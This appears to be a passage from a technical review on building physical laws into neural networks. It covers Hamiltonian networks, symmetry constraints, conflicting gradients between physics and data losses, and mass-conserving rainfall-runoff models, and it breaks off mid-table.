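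Energy conservation was the usual explanation, but a Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, which may differ from the true one. Suppose it learns p²/2 + 1.1(1 − cos q) for the pendulum above. If the pendulum starts at rest in the horizontal position, the learned energy stays at 1.1, while the true energy rises from 1 to 1.1 by the time the pendulum reaches the bottom. Gruver and colleagues plotted the violation of true energy against prediction error and found that Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs fell along the same line, so at a given prediction error, the Hamiltonian networks conserved true energy no better than the neural ODEs.

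Symplectic structure was tested by adding a penalty to the loss of a neural ODE. Let DF be the matrix of derivatives of the learned rates of change, and J the matrix that swaps positions and momenta and reverses the sign of one. Symplectic structure requires J·DF to be symmetric, so the penalty was the squared difference between J·DF and its transpose. This soft constraint encourages Hamiltonian form without making the network learn the Hamiltonian H. Even at the best penalty weight, the benefit was negligible. On some systems, the models that came closer to satisfying the constraint predicted worse.

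Second-order form accounted for most of the gain. A general neural ODE has to learn from data that velocity is the rate of change of position, and any error in this relation affects every later step. Building the relation in brought the neural ODE much closer to the Hamiltonian network in performance. Hamiltonian networks also did much better with separate kinetic and potential energy terms, which give them second-order form, than with a single network for the whole energy function.

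The Hamiltonian network still had an advantage on chains of pendulums, whose state consists of angles. In those coordinates the formula for the energy is fairly short, but the accelerations contain many more terms, so the energy is easier to learn. The advantage disappeared for pendulums on springs, described by x and y coordinates, because there the energy and the accelerations are about equally complicated. The network's remaining advantage therefore seems to come from having a simpler function to learn.

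These results did not hold in additional tests on a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, where the plain neural ODE beat both the second-order and the Hamiltonian versions. Gruver and colleagues suspect that the Hamiltonian networks were hard to train on those systems.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether Hamiltonian structure beats a neural ODE. One likely reason is that the models in the 2022 study were given labelled positions and momenta, whereas a model that learns from images has to learn its own coordinates. Second-order form provides less information when the positions aren't identified. The studies also differ in their systems, scores and tuning, so this explanation is uncertain.

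### Systems that lose energy

Gruver and colleagues next added drag to the pendulums. Ordinary Hamiltonian networks fitted these data poorly. Hamiltonian networks with an extra term for drag did well, but a second-order neural ODE, which does not assume Hamiltonian dynamics, matched them with a fraction of the parameters.

They also trained models on walking and hopping robots simulated in MuJoCo, which have motors and touch the ground. They trained on snippets of three consecutive states and tested over 200 steps. The second-order neural ODE did best, while the Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot and fit even the training data poorly.

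However, the second-order model also used a more accurate numerical method. The other models used the simplest scheme, which assumes that the current rate of change holds for the whole time step. The second-order model updated each position with the average of the old and newly predicted velocities. Some of its advantage on the robots may come from that averaging.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

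Research on symmetry has a more exact account of what happens when a built-in constraint does not suit the task. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way, as when mirroring a scene mirrors the robot's correct movement. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) divided built-in symmetries into three types, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, extended to tasks that mix them:

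- A symmetry is correct if the transformed input also occurs in the data and its right answer is the transformed answer. A robot that stacks a triangle on a cube can do the mirrored movement in the mirrored scene.
- It is incorrect if the transformed input occurs but has a different right answer. A robot that must always push the red cube to the left should not push it to the right in the mirrored scene.
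- It is extrinsic if the transformed input never occurs, so no data can confirm or contradict the symmetry.

Wang and colleagues prove a minimum error for a model constrained by an incorrect symmetry. If the constraint forces the model to give one answer for a group of inputs, the best numerical answer is the average of their true values, and the squared error is at least the variance of those values. In the tank example, d is the difference between the levels divided by √2, so at d = 2 each level lies √2 from their average. Forcing the levels to be equal therefore gives a squared error of at least 2 per tank. Noise adds 0.5, for the total of 2.5 reported earlier.

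The theory predicted a real network's errors fairly well. A classifier that ignores rotations and reflections cannot tell a printed 6 from a printed 9, so it should get half of each wrong and reach at most 90 percent accuracy over all ten digits. The real network reached 92.5 percent, slightly above the limit because in some fonts a rotated 9 differs from a 6. An ordinary network reached 96.6 percent. But the theorem does not account for noise from limited data, so a false symmetry could help when there are few examples, as the false law did with the tanks.

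Wang and colleagues show that an extrinsic symmetry, which the 2022 paper suggested could help learning, can also seriously harm it. In one experiment, a robot had to push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right. The two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred in the data. An ordinary network succeeded in 99.5 percent of tests, while a network with mirror symmetry built in succeeded in 71.5 percent. The symmetric network could not use left and right directly, so it had to learn which shades belonged to which side.

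This harm is similar to that caused by a true law that is irrelevant to the target. No measurement contradicts the constraint, but the constraint removes information the task needs.

### Relaxing the constraint

One response is to make the constraint soft. In *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) give each layer of a network two parallel parts, one that obeys the symmetry exactly and one that is unconstrained. They penalise the unconstrained weights more strongly, so the network uses them only for what the symmetric part cannot fit.

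For the two tanks, this means writing the levels as θ₁ = a + b₁ and θ₂ = a + b₂ and penalising κ(b₁² + b₂²), where κ is the penalty weight. For any pair of levels, the penalty is smallest when a is their average, so that b₁ and b₂ are each half the difference, with opposite signs. The penalty is then κ(θ₁ − θ₂)²/2, which is the earlier soft penalty with μ = κ/2. In this simple case, a relaxed architecture and a penalty in the loss are the same method, with the same trade-off between noise and bias.

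Finzi and colleagues tested the method on a double pendulum and on a task with rotating bodies. When the symmetry was exact, the relaxed network did about as well as the fully constrained one. When wind made the pendulum's symmetry approximate, the relaxed network beat both the constrained and the unconstrained networks. When the symmetry was wrong, the relaxed network matched the unconstrained one, while the constrained network failed.

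On the MuJoCo robots, the relaxed network reduced prediction error over 100 steps from 3.9 to 2.75 percent for a swimming robot, but raised it from 16 to 20 percent for a four-legged one. It also made training unstable when it controlled a humanoid robot. The relaxed network can represent everything the unconstrained network can, so these failures must come from training or from the strength of the preference for the constraint.

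*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tests a similar design in an almost symmetric world and calls it "a tunable dial, not a free lunch". It also warns that such tests can miss the broken symmetry. The disturbance ran along the vertical axis, so rotations about that axis left it unchanged, and testing only those rotations would have revealed no problem with the exact symmetry.

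### Physical structure in recent world models

A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action, so that a robot can plan. Several projects in 2026 built Hamiltonian structure into such models, nearly always in a relaxed form. *HaM-World* (2026) divides the latent state into positions, momenta and a context part that need not obey any energy law. The change in position at each step is

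Δq = (1 − α)Δq_net + α ∂H/∂p

where Δq_net comes from an unconstrained network and α, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the Hamiltonian part. The context part holds information about friction, contact and the task's reward. It is a sensible precaution for out-of-target prediction, because the reward predictor does not have to rely only on variables that the law has shaped.

On six simulated control tasks, *HaM-World* scored 10.3 percent higher on average than TD-MPC2, an established method, and it achieved the highest return under all 12 changes in conditions. Its ablations indicate that both the Hamiltonian part and a separate memory component contribute, but they do not show whether a second-order form alone would have done as well.

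In *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added a Hamiltonian rule with learned damping to large video models. Average success on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 66.7 to 68.5 percent. In a simpler simulation with a smaller model, the error in predicted acceleration over 30 steps fell by 16 percent, but the error in position barely fell, from 6.217 to 6.212. The predicted motion apparently became smoother but not much more accurate in position, and a constraint with no energy function might have had the same effect.

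Chen and colleagues compared their version mainly with the original models, but their method also adds networks that convert the latent state to positions and momenta and back, and a loss that matches the latent state over several future steps. Either addition could improve results even without Hamilton's equations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few random seeds and that their learned variables need not correspond to physical quantities.

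An ablation can also remove too much at once. The robot model in *DreamSAC* (2026) learns an energy function with a transformer that respects a symmetry. *DreamSAC* replaced this component with a standard network and tested a walking robot under 1.5 times normal gravity. The error was 4.97, compared with 1.07 and 1.19 when other components were removed. The component clearly matters, but the replacement changed both the energy function's symmetry and its architecture, so the test can't separate their effects. The same caution applies to the ablation of an economic latent model in the later case report.

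A fair comparison would keep the number of parameters, the numerical method and the extra losses the same, and tune each version separately. Even then, a constraint can help by making training easier rather than by ruling out wrong solutions. Comparing training errors helps separate these effects. If the constrained model also fits the training data better, as the wave model with a small residual penalty did in the previous section, easier training probably explains part of the improvement.

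### Coordinates, forces and training schedules

*LaWM* (Xiao and Ghaffari, 2026) compares a physics-based latent-dynamics model with alternatives on real videos of twelve kinds of motion. A fixed image model tracks an object and extracts its position, orientation, size and shape. A transition rule then predicts how these change, using the principle of least action, a formulation of classical mechanics, with learned terms for friction. The system's trajectory error was 40 percent lower than that of the strongest complete alternative, and 5.7 percent of its runs diverged, compared with 16.2 percent for the alternative.

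When Xiao and Ghaffari gave the same extracted coordinates to unconstrained transition networks, most of this advantage disappeared, and the networks matched the physical rule's accuracy. This agrees with the 2022 finding that the choice of coordinates can account for much of a physical model's apparent success.

The physical structure still had some value. Adding learned friction to an energy-conserving rule helped most on damped motion, as expected if the original law was false there. With identical coordinates, the physical rules also had lower average errors on kinds of motion absent from training. On long runs of 42 frames, the ranking depended on the training schedule. The best unconstrained networks did better under direct training, but the physical model did better when Xiao and Ghaffari used validation data to choose how to lengthen the prediction period during training.

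Small gains from a latent penalty can also depend on the dataset. *Phys-JEPA* (2026) forecasts electricity use and road traffic, with one penalty on individual latent states and another on how they change. Using both reduced the traffic error by 2.7 percent but made the electricity forecast worse than with no penalty. For electricity, the penalty on individual states worked best alone, reducing the error by 0.6 percent. A penalty on the forecasts themselves had almost no effect on traffic and raised the electricity error by 1.5 percent. The paper suggests that penalising how states change does harm when the physical description is too coarse to determine what happens next.

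### A Newtonian state that predicts less well

Second-order form can also arise without an explicit equation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined a transformer that predicted planetary orbits very accurately. It found that the model had learned different laws of gravitation for different slices of the data and showed little tendency towards Newtonian mechanics.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed how many past positions such a network could use. Under Newton's second-order law, the last two positions are enough to determine the next over a short interval. They gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs to make it tolerate its own errors. They then looked for physical quantities in its internal state using linear probes (simple regressions on that state).

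With two past positions, the probes recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect. With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the probes now recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The first network had learned something like Newton's account of forces, and the second something like Kepler's account of ellipses.

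The Keplerian network predicted better because it could average out noise over many past positions. When velocity is estimated from only two positions, small errors in them cause a large error in the estimate. Both descriptions of an orbit are true, but on these data the restriction to two positions, which produced the more fundamental description, also discarded useful information.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike those in training. When a second planet pulls on the first, the first planet's orbit is no longer an exact Kepler ellipse, but Newton's law still holds. However, the network was trained only on orbits around a single sun, and they did not test it with a second planet.

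## Experiments on competing objectives: when a second loss harms the first

When a law penalty acts on a latent state that must also predict something else, the same parameters must reduce two losses, the second of which machine-learning researchers call an auxiliary task. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) write the objective as a main loss plus λ times an auxiliary loss, and evaluate the result only on the main task. For out-of-target prediction, the main loss is the error in the target and the auxiliary loss is the latent state's residual under the law. The penalty can harm target prediction by shrinking a signal that the prediction needs, by taking up capacity in a small latent state, or by moving the parameters in a direction that increases the target error during training.

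### Lost signals and limited capacity

In the tank example, a read-out could undo the shrinking by multiplying by a larger number. This works less well if noise enters after the shrinking, or if weight decay keeps the read-out's multipliers small. A residual penalty can also remove the signal completely, because a latent state z that is always zero satisfies the cooling law dz/dt = −kz exactly.

Limited capacity can make a second loss harm the first even when the latent state cannot shrink. Suppose the inputs are two independent signals, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. The target is x₁, the law concerns x₂, and the latent state is a single number, z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁² + b₂² = 1. The best linear read-out of x₁ then has a squared error of b₂², and that of x₂ has a squared error of b₁². Training minimises b₂² + λb₁², where λ is the weight on the physics loss. The best choice is z = x₁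 when λ is below 1, which gives zero target error, but it switches to z = x₂ when λ exceeds 1, and the target error jumps to 1. With a second latent number, both errors could be zero for any λ.

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, proved a general version for linear models. If the shared state has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks, an optimum exists that gives each task the same solution it would get if trained alone. The extra capacity therefore prevents tasks from either harming or helping one another.

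They also trained one network on six text-classification tasks. Its shared state had 100 numbers, and its accuracy averaged 85.1 percent, compared with 82.6 percent for six separate networks whose states had 1,205 numbers in total. But its accuracy at sorting questions by type was only 78.7 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the network trained on that task alone.

Similar tasks can interfere too. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, two regression tasks had almost the same coefficients, but their inputs varied mostly in different directions. Adding the second task worsened performance on the first until the second had many samples. By analogy, a law closely related to the target could still do harm if its collocation points cover different conditions from the target's data.

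### Opposing gradients, worked by hand

A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, the target's gradient is g = (1, 0) and the law's gradient is h = (−2, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is

g · h / (|g||h|) = −2/√5 ≈ −0.89

A negative cosine means the gradients conflict. Their unweighted sum is (−1, 1), so a gradient descent step of size 0.01 moves the parameters by (0.01, −0.01). To first order, the target loss changes by 1 × 0.01 + 0 × (−0.01) = +0.01, and the law loss by −2 × 0.01 + 1 × (−0.01) = −0.03. The total loss therefore falls by 0.02 even though the target loss rises.

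Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, remove the conflict by subtracting from each gradient its component along the other:

g′ = g − (g · h/|h|²)h = (1, 0) + 0.4(−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

h′ = h − (g · h/|g|²)g = (−2, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum, (0.2, 1.4), lowers both losses. A modeller interested only in the target could instead project only the law's gradient or drop it.

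| Update | Direction | Change in target loss | Change in law loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Both gradients projected | (0.2, 1.4) | −0.002 | −0.01 |
| Only the law's gradient projected | (1, 1) | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Law's gradient dropped | (1, 0) | −0.01 | +0.02 |

A smaller penalty weight would also have worked here. The projected sum, 3g + 1.4h, points in the same direction as the sum with a penalty weight of about 0.47, and any weight between 0.4 and 0.5 lowers both losses. *Lantern* (2026), which added physics penalties to a model that simulates particle detectors, argues that scalar weights cannot change the direction of the physics gradient to remove a conflict. That is true, but they do change the direction of the sum. The right weight changes from step to step, however, so a fixed weight will sometimes be too large.

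### Early remedies

Du and colleagues use the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine with the main gradient is not negative. They prove that, with small enough steps, training then converges to a stationary point of the main loss, but they do not prove that it converges faster.

They tested the rule on pairs of image classes. For similar pairs, such as catamarans and trimarans, the two tasks' gradients agreed more and the auxiliary task sped up early learning. For unrelated pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, the cosine similarity between the gradients was mostly negative, and training on the plain sum of the two losses did worse than training on the main task alone. The rule eventually recovered the accuracy of training on the main task alone, but it did not begin to block the auxiliary task until about step 15,000, perhaps because cosine estimates from small batches are noisy.

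Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to do harm when one is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other more. They point out that conflict alone is not harmful, because the summed gradient is still the right direction for reducing the total loss. Gradient surgery raised performance by more than 30 percentage points on some reinforcement-learning problems.

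Later comparisons cast doubt on how much of the gain came from removing conflict. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that a plain sum of the losses with standard regularisation matched or beat the specialised optimisers. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found no gain from these methods over conventional training on a weighted sum in large experiments on language and images.

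Auxiliary tasks still often harm the target task when nobody tunes their weight. In *ForkMerge* (2023), giving both tasks equal weight worsened performance on the target in 23 of 30 pairs of image tasks. The best weight depended on the pair. An auxiliary task using photographs improved performance on paintings up to a certain weight, but harmed performance on quick drawings at any weight.

### Conflict inside physics-informed networks

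An ordinary physics-informed network also has losses for the equation, the boundary values and the starting values. Kim and N'guessan (2026) stress in *Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that these losses all constrain the same physical quantity, so they are not separate tasks. If the equation and the other conditions are correct, the true solution satisfies them all, and any conflict between the losses is only a difficulty in finding that solution.

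*Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (2026) explains why such conflict is common. Once a network nearly satisfies the equation, a step that corrects its boundary values usually raises the residual, so the residual's gradient opposes that step. In the coffee example, a network that has learned 30e^(−t) has zero residual, but its curve starts 30 degrees too cold. To reach 60e^(−t), the network may have to pass through curves that violate the cooling law.

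Liu, Chu and Thuerey (2024), in *ConFIG*, designed an update that reduces each loss at a rate proportional to the length of its gradient. In the worked example, the update's direction is about (0.24, 1). They tested it on Burgers' equation, the Schrödinger equation and two fluid flows. With two losses, only ConFIG and gradient surgery beat Adam, the standard optimiser, on all four problems, and ConFIG beat surgery on each. ConFIG greatly reduced the errors in the boundary and starting values but let the residual rise slightly. With three losses, surgery beat ConFIG on the Burgers and Schrödinger equations.

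These results average three runs, each scored at its best test result during training, which probably makes every method look a little better than it would in use. A faster version of ConFIG, which computes the gradient of only one loss per step, was the most accurate for a given running time. Liu and colleagues say that removing conflict does not solve some problems, such as chaotic systems.

The Adam optimiser can bring the conflict back because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, this turns the projected update (0.2, 1.4) into (1, 1), which raises the law loss. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) added three lines of code to ConFIG to correct the update after Adam has processed it, and reported consistent improvements. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) tested a similar correction on ten problems.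 At each step, it compared the corrected update with an uncorrected one of the same length, and found that most of the benefit came from the change in direction.

Another approach is to use an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss. In *Gradient Alignment in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, Wang, Bhartari and colleagues (2025) identify conflicting gradient directions as a main obstacle to training and find that such optimisers reduce the conflict. With one called SOAP, they improved accuracy by a factor of 2 to 10 over existing methods and solved flows at Reynolds numbers up to 10,000.

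These gains may not come from reduced conflict between gradients. *Einstein Fields* (2025), which trains networks to represent solutions of general relativity, also compared the two optimisers. Adam's gradients were about twice as well aligned as SOAP's in almost every pass through the data, yet SOAP's training loss was 100 times lower. An optimiser that accounts for curvature can take better steps even when the gradients conflict.

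Kim and N'guessan conclude that no single remedy suits every problem. They train an unmodified network for 1,000 steps and check whether the gradients of its losses point in opposing directions or only differ in size. In over 60 test configurations, standard problems with three losses mostly had gradients in opposing directions. Problems that also required learning an unknown physical constant mostly had gradients of unequal size, and reweighting the losses was often enough. In their benchmarks, ConFIG's error was 20 times that of gradient surgery on Burgers' equation (0.096 compared with 0.0048), but about a quarter of gradient surgery's on the Helmholtz equation.

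### Adaptive weights against a plain baseline

Many methods adjust the penalty weights during training, for example by giving more weight to a loss with a small gradient. von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (*PINNeval*, 2026) argue that researchers often test these methods in an outdated training set-up, so the conclusions may not hold in a stronger one. They compared four adaptive methods with fixed weights on nine equations, using a strong optimiser and ten runs per method. An adaptive method that balances gradient sizes had the lowest error on five equations, and fixed weights had the lowest on three. Two of the other adaptive methods failed to train on at least one equation.

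The choice of optimiser made a much larger difference. von Bargen and colleagues added a final training stage with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss, and reduced the error on one equation by a factor of 17,000. The network size was unchanged, so its capacity had not been what limited the accuracy.

In *Complementary, Not Cumulative*, Shah (2026) tested published techniques one at a time on the flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices from alternate sides. Although the equation was correct, a network trained on it without flow measurements failed to reproduce the vortices, so Shah added 1 percent of the simulated flow data to the plain baseline.

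| Training | Velocity along the channel | Velocity across the channel | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law only | 68.3 | 86.2 | 118.4 |
| Data only | 21.6 | 108.3 | 35.5 |
| Law and data (baseline) | 19.8 | 70.5 | 36.1 |
| Baseline with Fourier features | 19.4 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
| Baseline with causal weighting | 19.2 | 70.5 | 35.4 |
| Baseline with sine activations | 19.5 | 70.5 | 35.3 |
| Baseline with a hard boundary constraint | 22.2 | 72.4 | 45.0 |
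| Baseline with self-adaptive weights | 36.1 | 89.8 | 91.6 |
| Sine activations and causal weighting | 7.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| The same with self-adaptive weights | 21.8 | 75.7 | 37.9 |

Fourier features and sine activations help a network represent rapid oscillations, and causal weighting makes later times count only after the network fits earlier ones. None of them helped much alone, but a network with both sine activations and causal weighting reproduced the vortices. Training a larger network with this combination for longer reduced the average error to 4.1 percent.

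Self-adaptive weights worsened the results both alone and in combination. This method raises each weight to increase the loss while training adjusts the network to reduce it. The weight on the data rose first and the weight on the law last, and all the weights reached their upper limit. Training became unstable early.

The table also shows that a law can reduce the error without making the prediction more informative. Adding the law to the data lowered the error in the velocity across the channel from 108.3 to 70.5 percent. The baseline network, trained with both, predicted almost no oscillation, while the data-only network predicted oscillations of about the right size at the wrong times. An oscillation with random timing has a typical error about 1.4 times that of a flat line, so the flatter prediction has the lower error.

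A penalty can even favour such flat predictions. When Shah added Fourier features to the successful combination, the initial residual was 79 times larger. The network reduced it by predicting nearly constant values everywhere, which makes all the derivatives in the equation close to zero. The law loss fell to about 0.000004, but the error in the velocity across the channel was 99.8 percent. The latent state that is always zero satisfies the cooling law in the same way.

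Shah studied one flow with limited computing resources and did not train most of the networks to convergence, so some techniques might have helped with more training. Techniques that failed alone might also help when combined. In *Self-adaptive weighting and sampling for physics-informed neural networks* (2025), neither adaptive weights nor adaptive collocation points were reliable alone on four test problems, but using both was more accurate.

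### When the conflict is not a training problem

These remedies assume that one set of parameters can satisfy all the losses. Du and colleagues give an example in which this is impossible. The main loss is (θ − 10)², which is lowest at 10, and the auxiliary loss is θ², which is lowest at 0. If θ starts at −20, both losses push it upwards until it reaches 0, but between 0 and 10 they push in opposite directions. Minimising the plain sum of the losses takes θ to 5, and dropping the auxiliary gradient whenever it conflicts takes θ to 10. Gradient surgery stops just past 0, or at 10 if θ starts at 20, because projecting two exactly opposite gradients leaves no update.

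Yu and colleagues prove that gradient surgery can stop at such points, though they expect this to be rare in practice because noisy gradients are seldom exactly opposite. The cosine also does not show which loss is wrong. It is −1 at every value between 0 and 10, but the right answer is 10 if the readings are accurate and the law is false, and may be 0 if the law is true and the instrument is faulty.

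To prevent overfitting, a penalty must conflict with the data at some point. The coffee parabola fits all three readings exactly, so any move from it towards the true cooling curve raises the data error. A rule that drops the physics loss whenever its gradient conflicts with the data loss gradient would let training settle on the parabola. The guarantee from Du and colleagues covers only the training loss, so it doesn't ensure accuracy at the times that matter.

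Training on the two losses at different times avoids simultaneous conflict but does not guarantee a benefit. *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) trained networks on related equations before adapting them to a new one. In one comparison, the adapted network's error was 0.186, compared with 0.094 for a network trained from scratch, and tripling the length of the adaptation made no difference. A possible reason, given in *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators* (2026), is that training on labels changes which parameter errors matter most. A network that solves the physics more accurately before adaptation may therefore predict less accurately afterwards.

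An irrelevant law does not always conflict with the target loss. Suppose the target loss depends on one parameter and the law's loss on another, so that their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between them is zero, so the target loss falls equally fast with or without the law, and gradient surgery changes nothing. If the law interferes with an unrelated target, as it might with the volatility forecasts in the later case report, removing the conflict can at best restore the accuracy of a model trained without the law. The law can improve on that accuracy only if it carries information about the target.

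## Field data: water, climate and laws that measurements do not obey

Conflicting gradients do not show whether the law or the data are wrong. Experimenters know the answer in simulations, but field scientists usually do not, and even a law as well established as the conservation of water can disagree with instrument records. Hydrologists can test what happens in such cases using daily records from hundreds of rivers. Most of their tests build the law into the model instead of adding a penalty to the loss, an important difference when the records do not balance.

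### A river basin with faulty rain gauges

Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a river basin in a year. (Hydrologists express volumes of water as a depth spread over the whole basin.) 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm leaves through the river, so the water balances. But the rain gauges miss 10 percent of the rain and record 900 mm. A model that conserves water exactly and has the right figure for evaporation must predict a flow of 900 − 600 = 300 mm, so the 10 percent error in rain becomes a 25 percent error in flow.

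A model without the law can simply learn that 900 mm of recorded rain goes with 400 mm of flow. A loss penalty gives something in between. If the model chooses the flow Q that minimises

(Q − 400)² + μ(Q − 300)²

the answer is Q = (400 + 300μ)/(1 + μ), which is 391 mm for a penalty weight μ of 0.1 and 350 mm for a weight of 1. A modeller who sees the predictions getting worse can turn μ down. A hard constraint has no such setting.

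Few basins have good measurements of evaporation, so most conserving models estimate it. Such a model can make up for rain that the gauges miss by lowering its evaporation estimate from 600 to 500 mm, which nobody checks, and still predict the flow perfectly. The two errors stop cancelling when conditions change. In a wet year with 1,500 mm of rain and the same 600 mm of evaporation, the river carries 900 mm. The gauges record 1,350 mm, so the model predicts 1,350 − 500 = 850 mm. The gauges now miss 150 mm, and the low evaporation estimate offsets only 100 mm of that.

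If the gauges record too much rain, a model that conserves mass can always remove the surplus as extra evaporation. Correcting for too little recorded rain is harder. Suppose a storm drops 100 mm on soaked ground and 95 mm runs off into the river, but the gauges record only 90 mm of rain. Unless the model has water left over from earlier days, it can release at most 90 mm, however well it is trained.

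### How much exact conservation costs

In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that this problem might explain why neural networks predict river flow better than traditional models do. Traditional models have to balance the recorded water, while networks can learn the regular errors in the records. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested the idea on 530 river basins in the United States. They compared three models:

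- An LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries information from earlier days in memory cells and does not have to conserve anything.
- A mass-conserving LSTM, whose memory cells hold millimetres of water. Each day it divides the recorded rain among the cells, moves water between them and releases some of it. The shares always add up to one, so no water appears or disappears. Some cells collect water that never reaches the river, such as evaporation.
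- The Sacramento model, a traditional "conceptual" model, which represents a basin as a few connected storages with fixed formulas for the flow between them. It also conserves water.

They ran each model with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, which differ in their long-term totals. They scored the models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. The median scores were as follows.

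| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With Daymet, exact conservation accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model, and that 0.01 is within the margin of error. With NLDAS, it accounts for none of the gap. Frame and colleagues conclude that conservation harms prediction, but Beven's explanation covers only a small part of the gap. They attribute most of it to the fixed formulas in the traditional model. Those formulas are simplifications, so they resemble a false law more than a true law that the data don't fit. Some of the gap may also arise because the networks learned from all the basins at once, while the Sacramento model was fitted to each basin separately.

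However, conservation appears to hurt performance more when the models are compared by mutual information, which is how much one can infer about the measured flow from the predicted flow. With Daymet, it was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the mass-conserving version and 0.33 for the Sacramento model, so conservation accounts for about 40 percent of the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model. The share was similar with NLDAS.

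The evidence that enforcing conservation makes predictions worse is also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. On another standard score, the LSTM did better in 323 basins and the mass-conserving version in 208 with Daymet data. With NLDAS data, the mass-conserving version did better in 282 basins and the LSTM in 249. *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* (2023) notes that hydrologists have not reached a consensus on the matter.

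The Sacramento model predicted far too much flow in the eastern basins when it used Daymet, so Frame and colleagues infer that Daymet overestimates the rain there. Yet both networks predicted better with Daymet than with NLDAS. Daymet's errors were evidently regular enough to learn, and the dataset was otherwise more informative. The experiment was also a fairly easy test of conservation, because the mass-conserving network can send surplus rain to cells that never drain to the river but cannot make up for missing rain.

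### Conservation in flood years

In *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) expected conservation to help most in storms larger than any in the training data, but they found the opposite. The reason to expect a benefit is that an ordinary LSTM could lose track of some of the water, whereas a conserving one has to store or release it.

They used 498 basins and NLDAS rainfall. In one test they trained the models on 1981–1995 and tested them on 1996–2014. In the other they trained only on years without a large flood (one of a size reached only about once in five years) and tested on years with one. They also scored the US government's process-based National Water Model, but its developers had calibrated it on different years, so its scores are only roughly comparable.

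| Test years | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model | National Water Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2014 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Years with a large flood | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The scores are higher in flood years because flow varies more in wet conditions, so an error of the same size lowers the score less. The useful comparison is therefore between models in the same row. Conserving mass made almost no difference to the score in the first test but lowered it by 0.04 in the second. For the highest 2 percent of flows in flood years, the LSTM's predictions were 17 percent too low and the mass-conserving version's 24 percent too low.

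Frame and colleagues argue that a constraint can only shrink the set of functions a network can represent, so it is useful only if it helps training find a better one. They count regularisation as one such form of help. In the first test, the models learned from roughly 2.7 million readings, taken daily for 15 years on about 500 rivers, which leaves little noise for a regulariser to remove. Similarly, in the tank example, a slightly false law helped when there were three readings per tank and did harm when there were a hundred.

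### A placebo for hydrology

Besides conservation of water, a traditional model assumes storages for snow, soil and groundwater, and rules for how water moves between them. To test whether these storages and rules help a network, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) replaced them with ones that make no physical sense in *To bucket or not to bucket?*.

Their hybrid models have two stages. An LSTM reads the weather and the basin's characteristics and outputs a new set of parameters for every day. A conceptual model then uses those parameters to calculate the flow. The physics is therefore built into the last stage, and the loss contains only the error in river flow. They tried three conceptual models:

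- SHM (the Simple Hydrological Model), a plausible model with separate storages for snow, soil, and fast, intermediate and slow flow.
- Bucket, a single storage that loses water to evaporation and the river.
- NonSense, which sends rain first into the slow groundwater storage, then into the intermediate one, and only then into the soil, from which it enters the river.

The models were trained on data from 1980–1997 and tested on data from 1998–2008 in 669 British basins. The first two columns of numbers show median efficiencies for river flow, and the last column is explained below.

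| Conceptual model | Alone | With the LSTM | Correlation with soil moisture (with the LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
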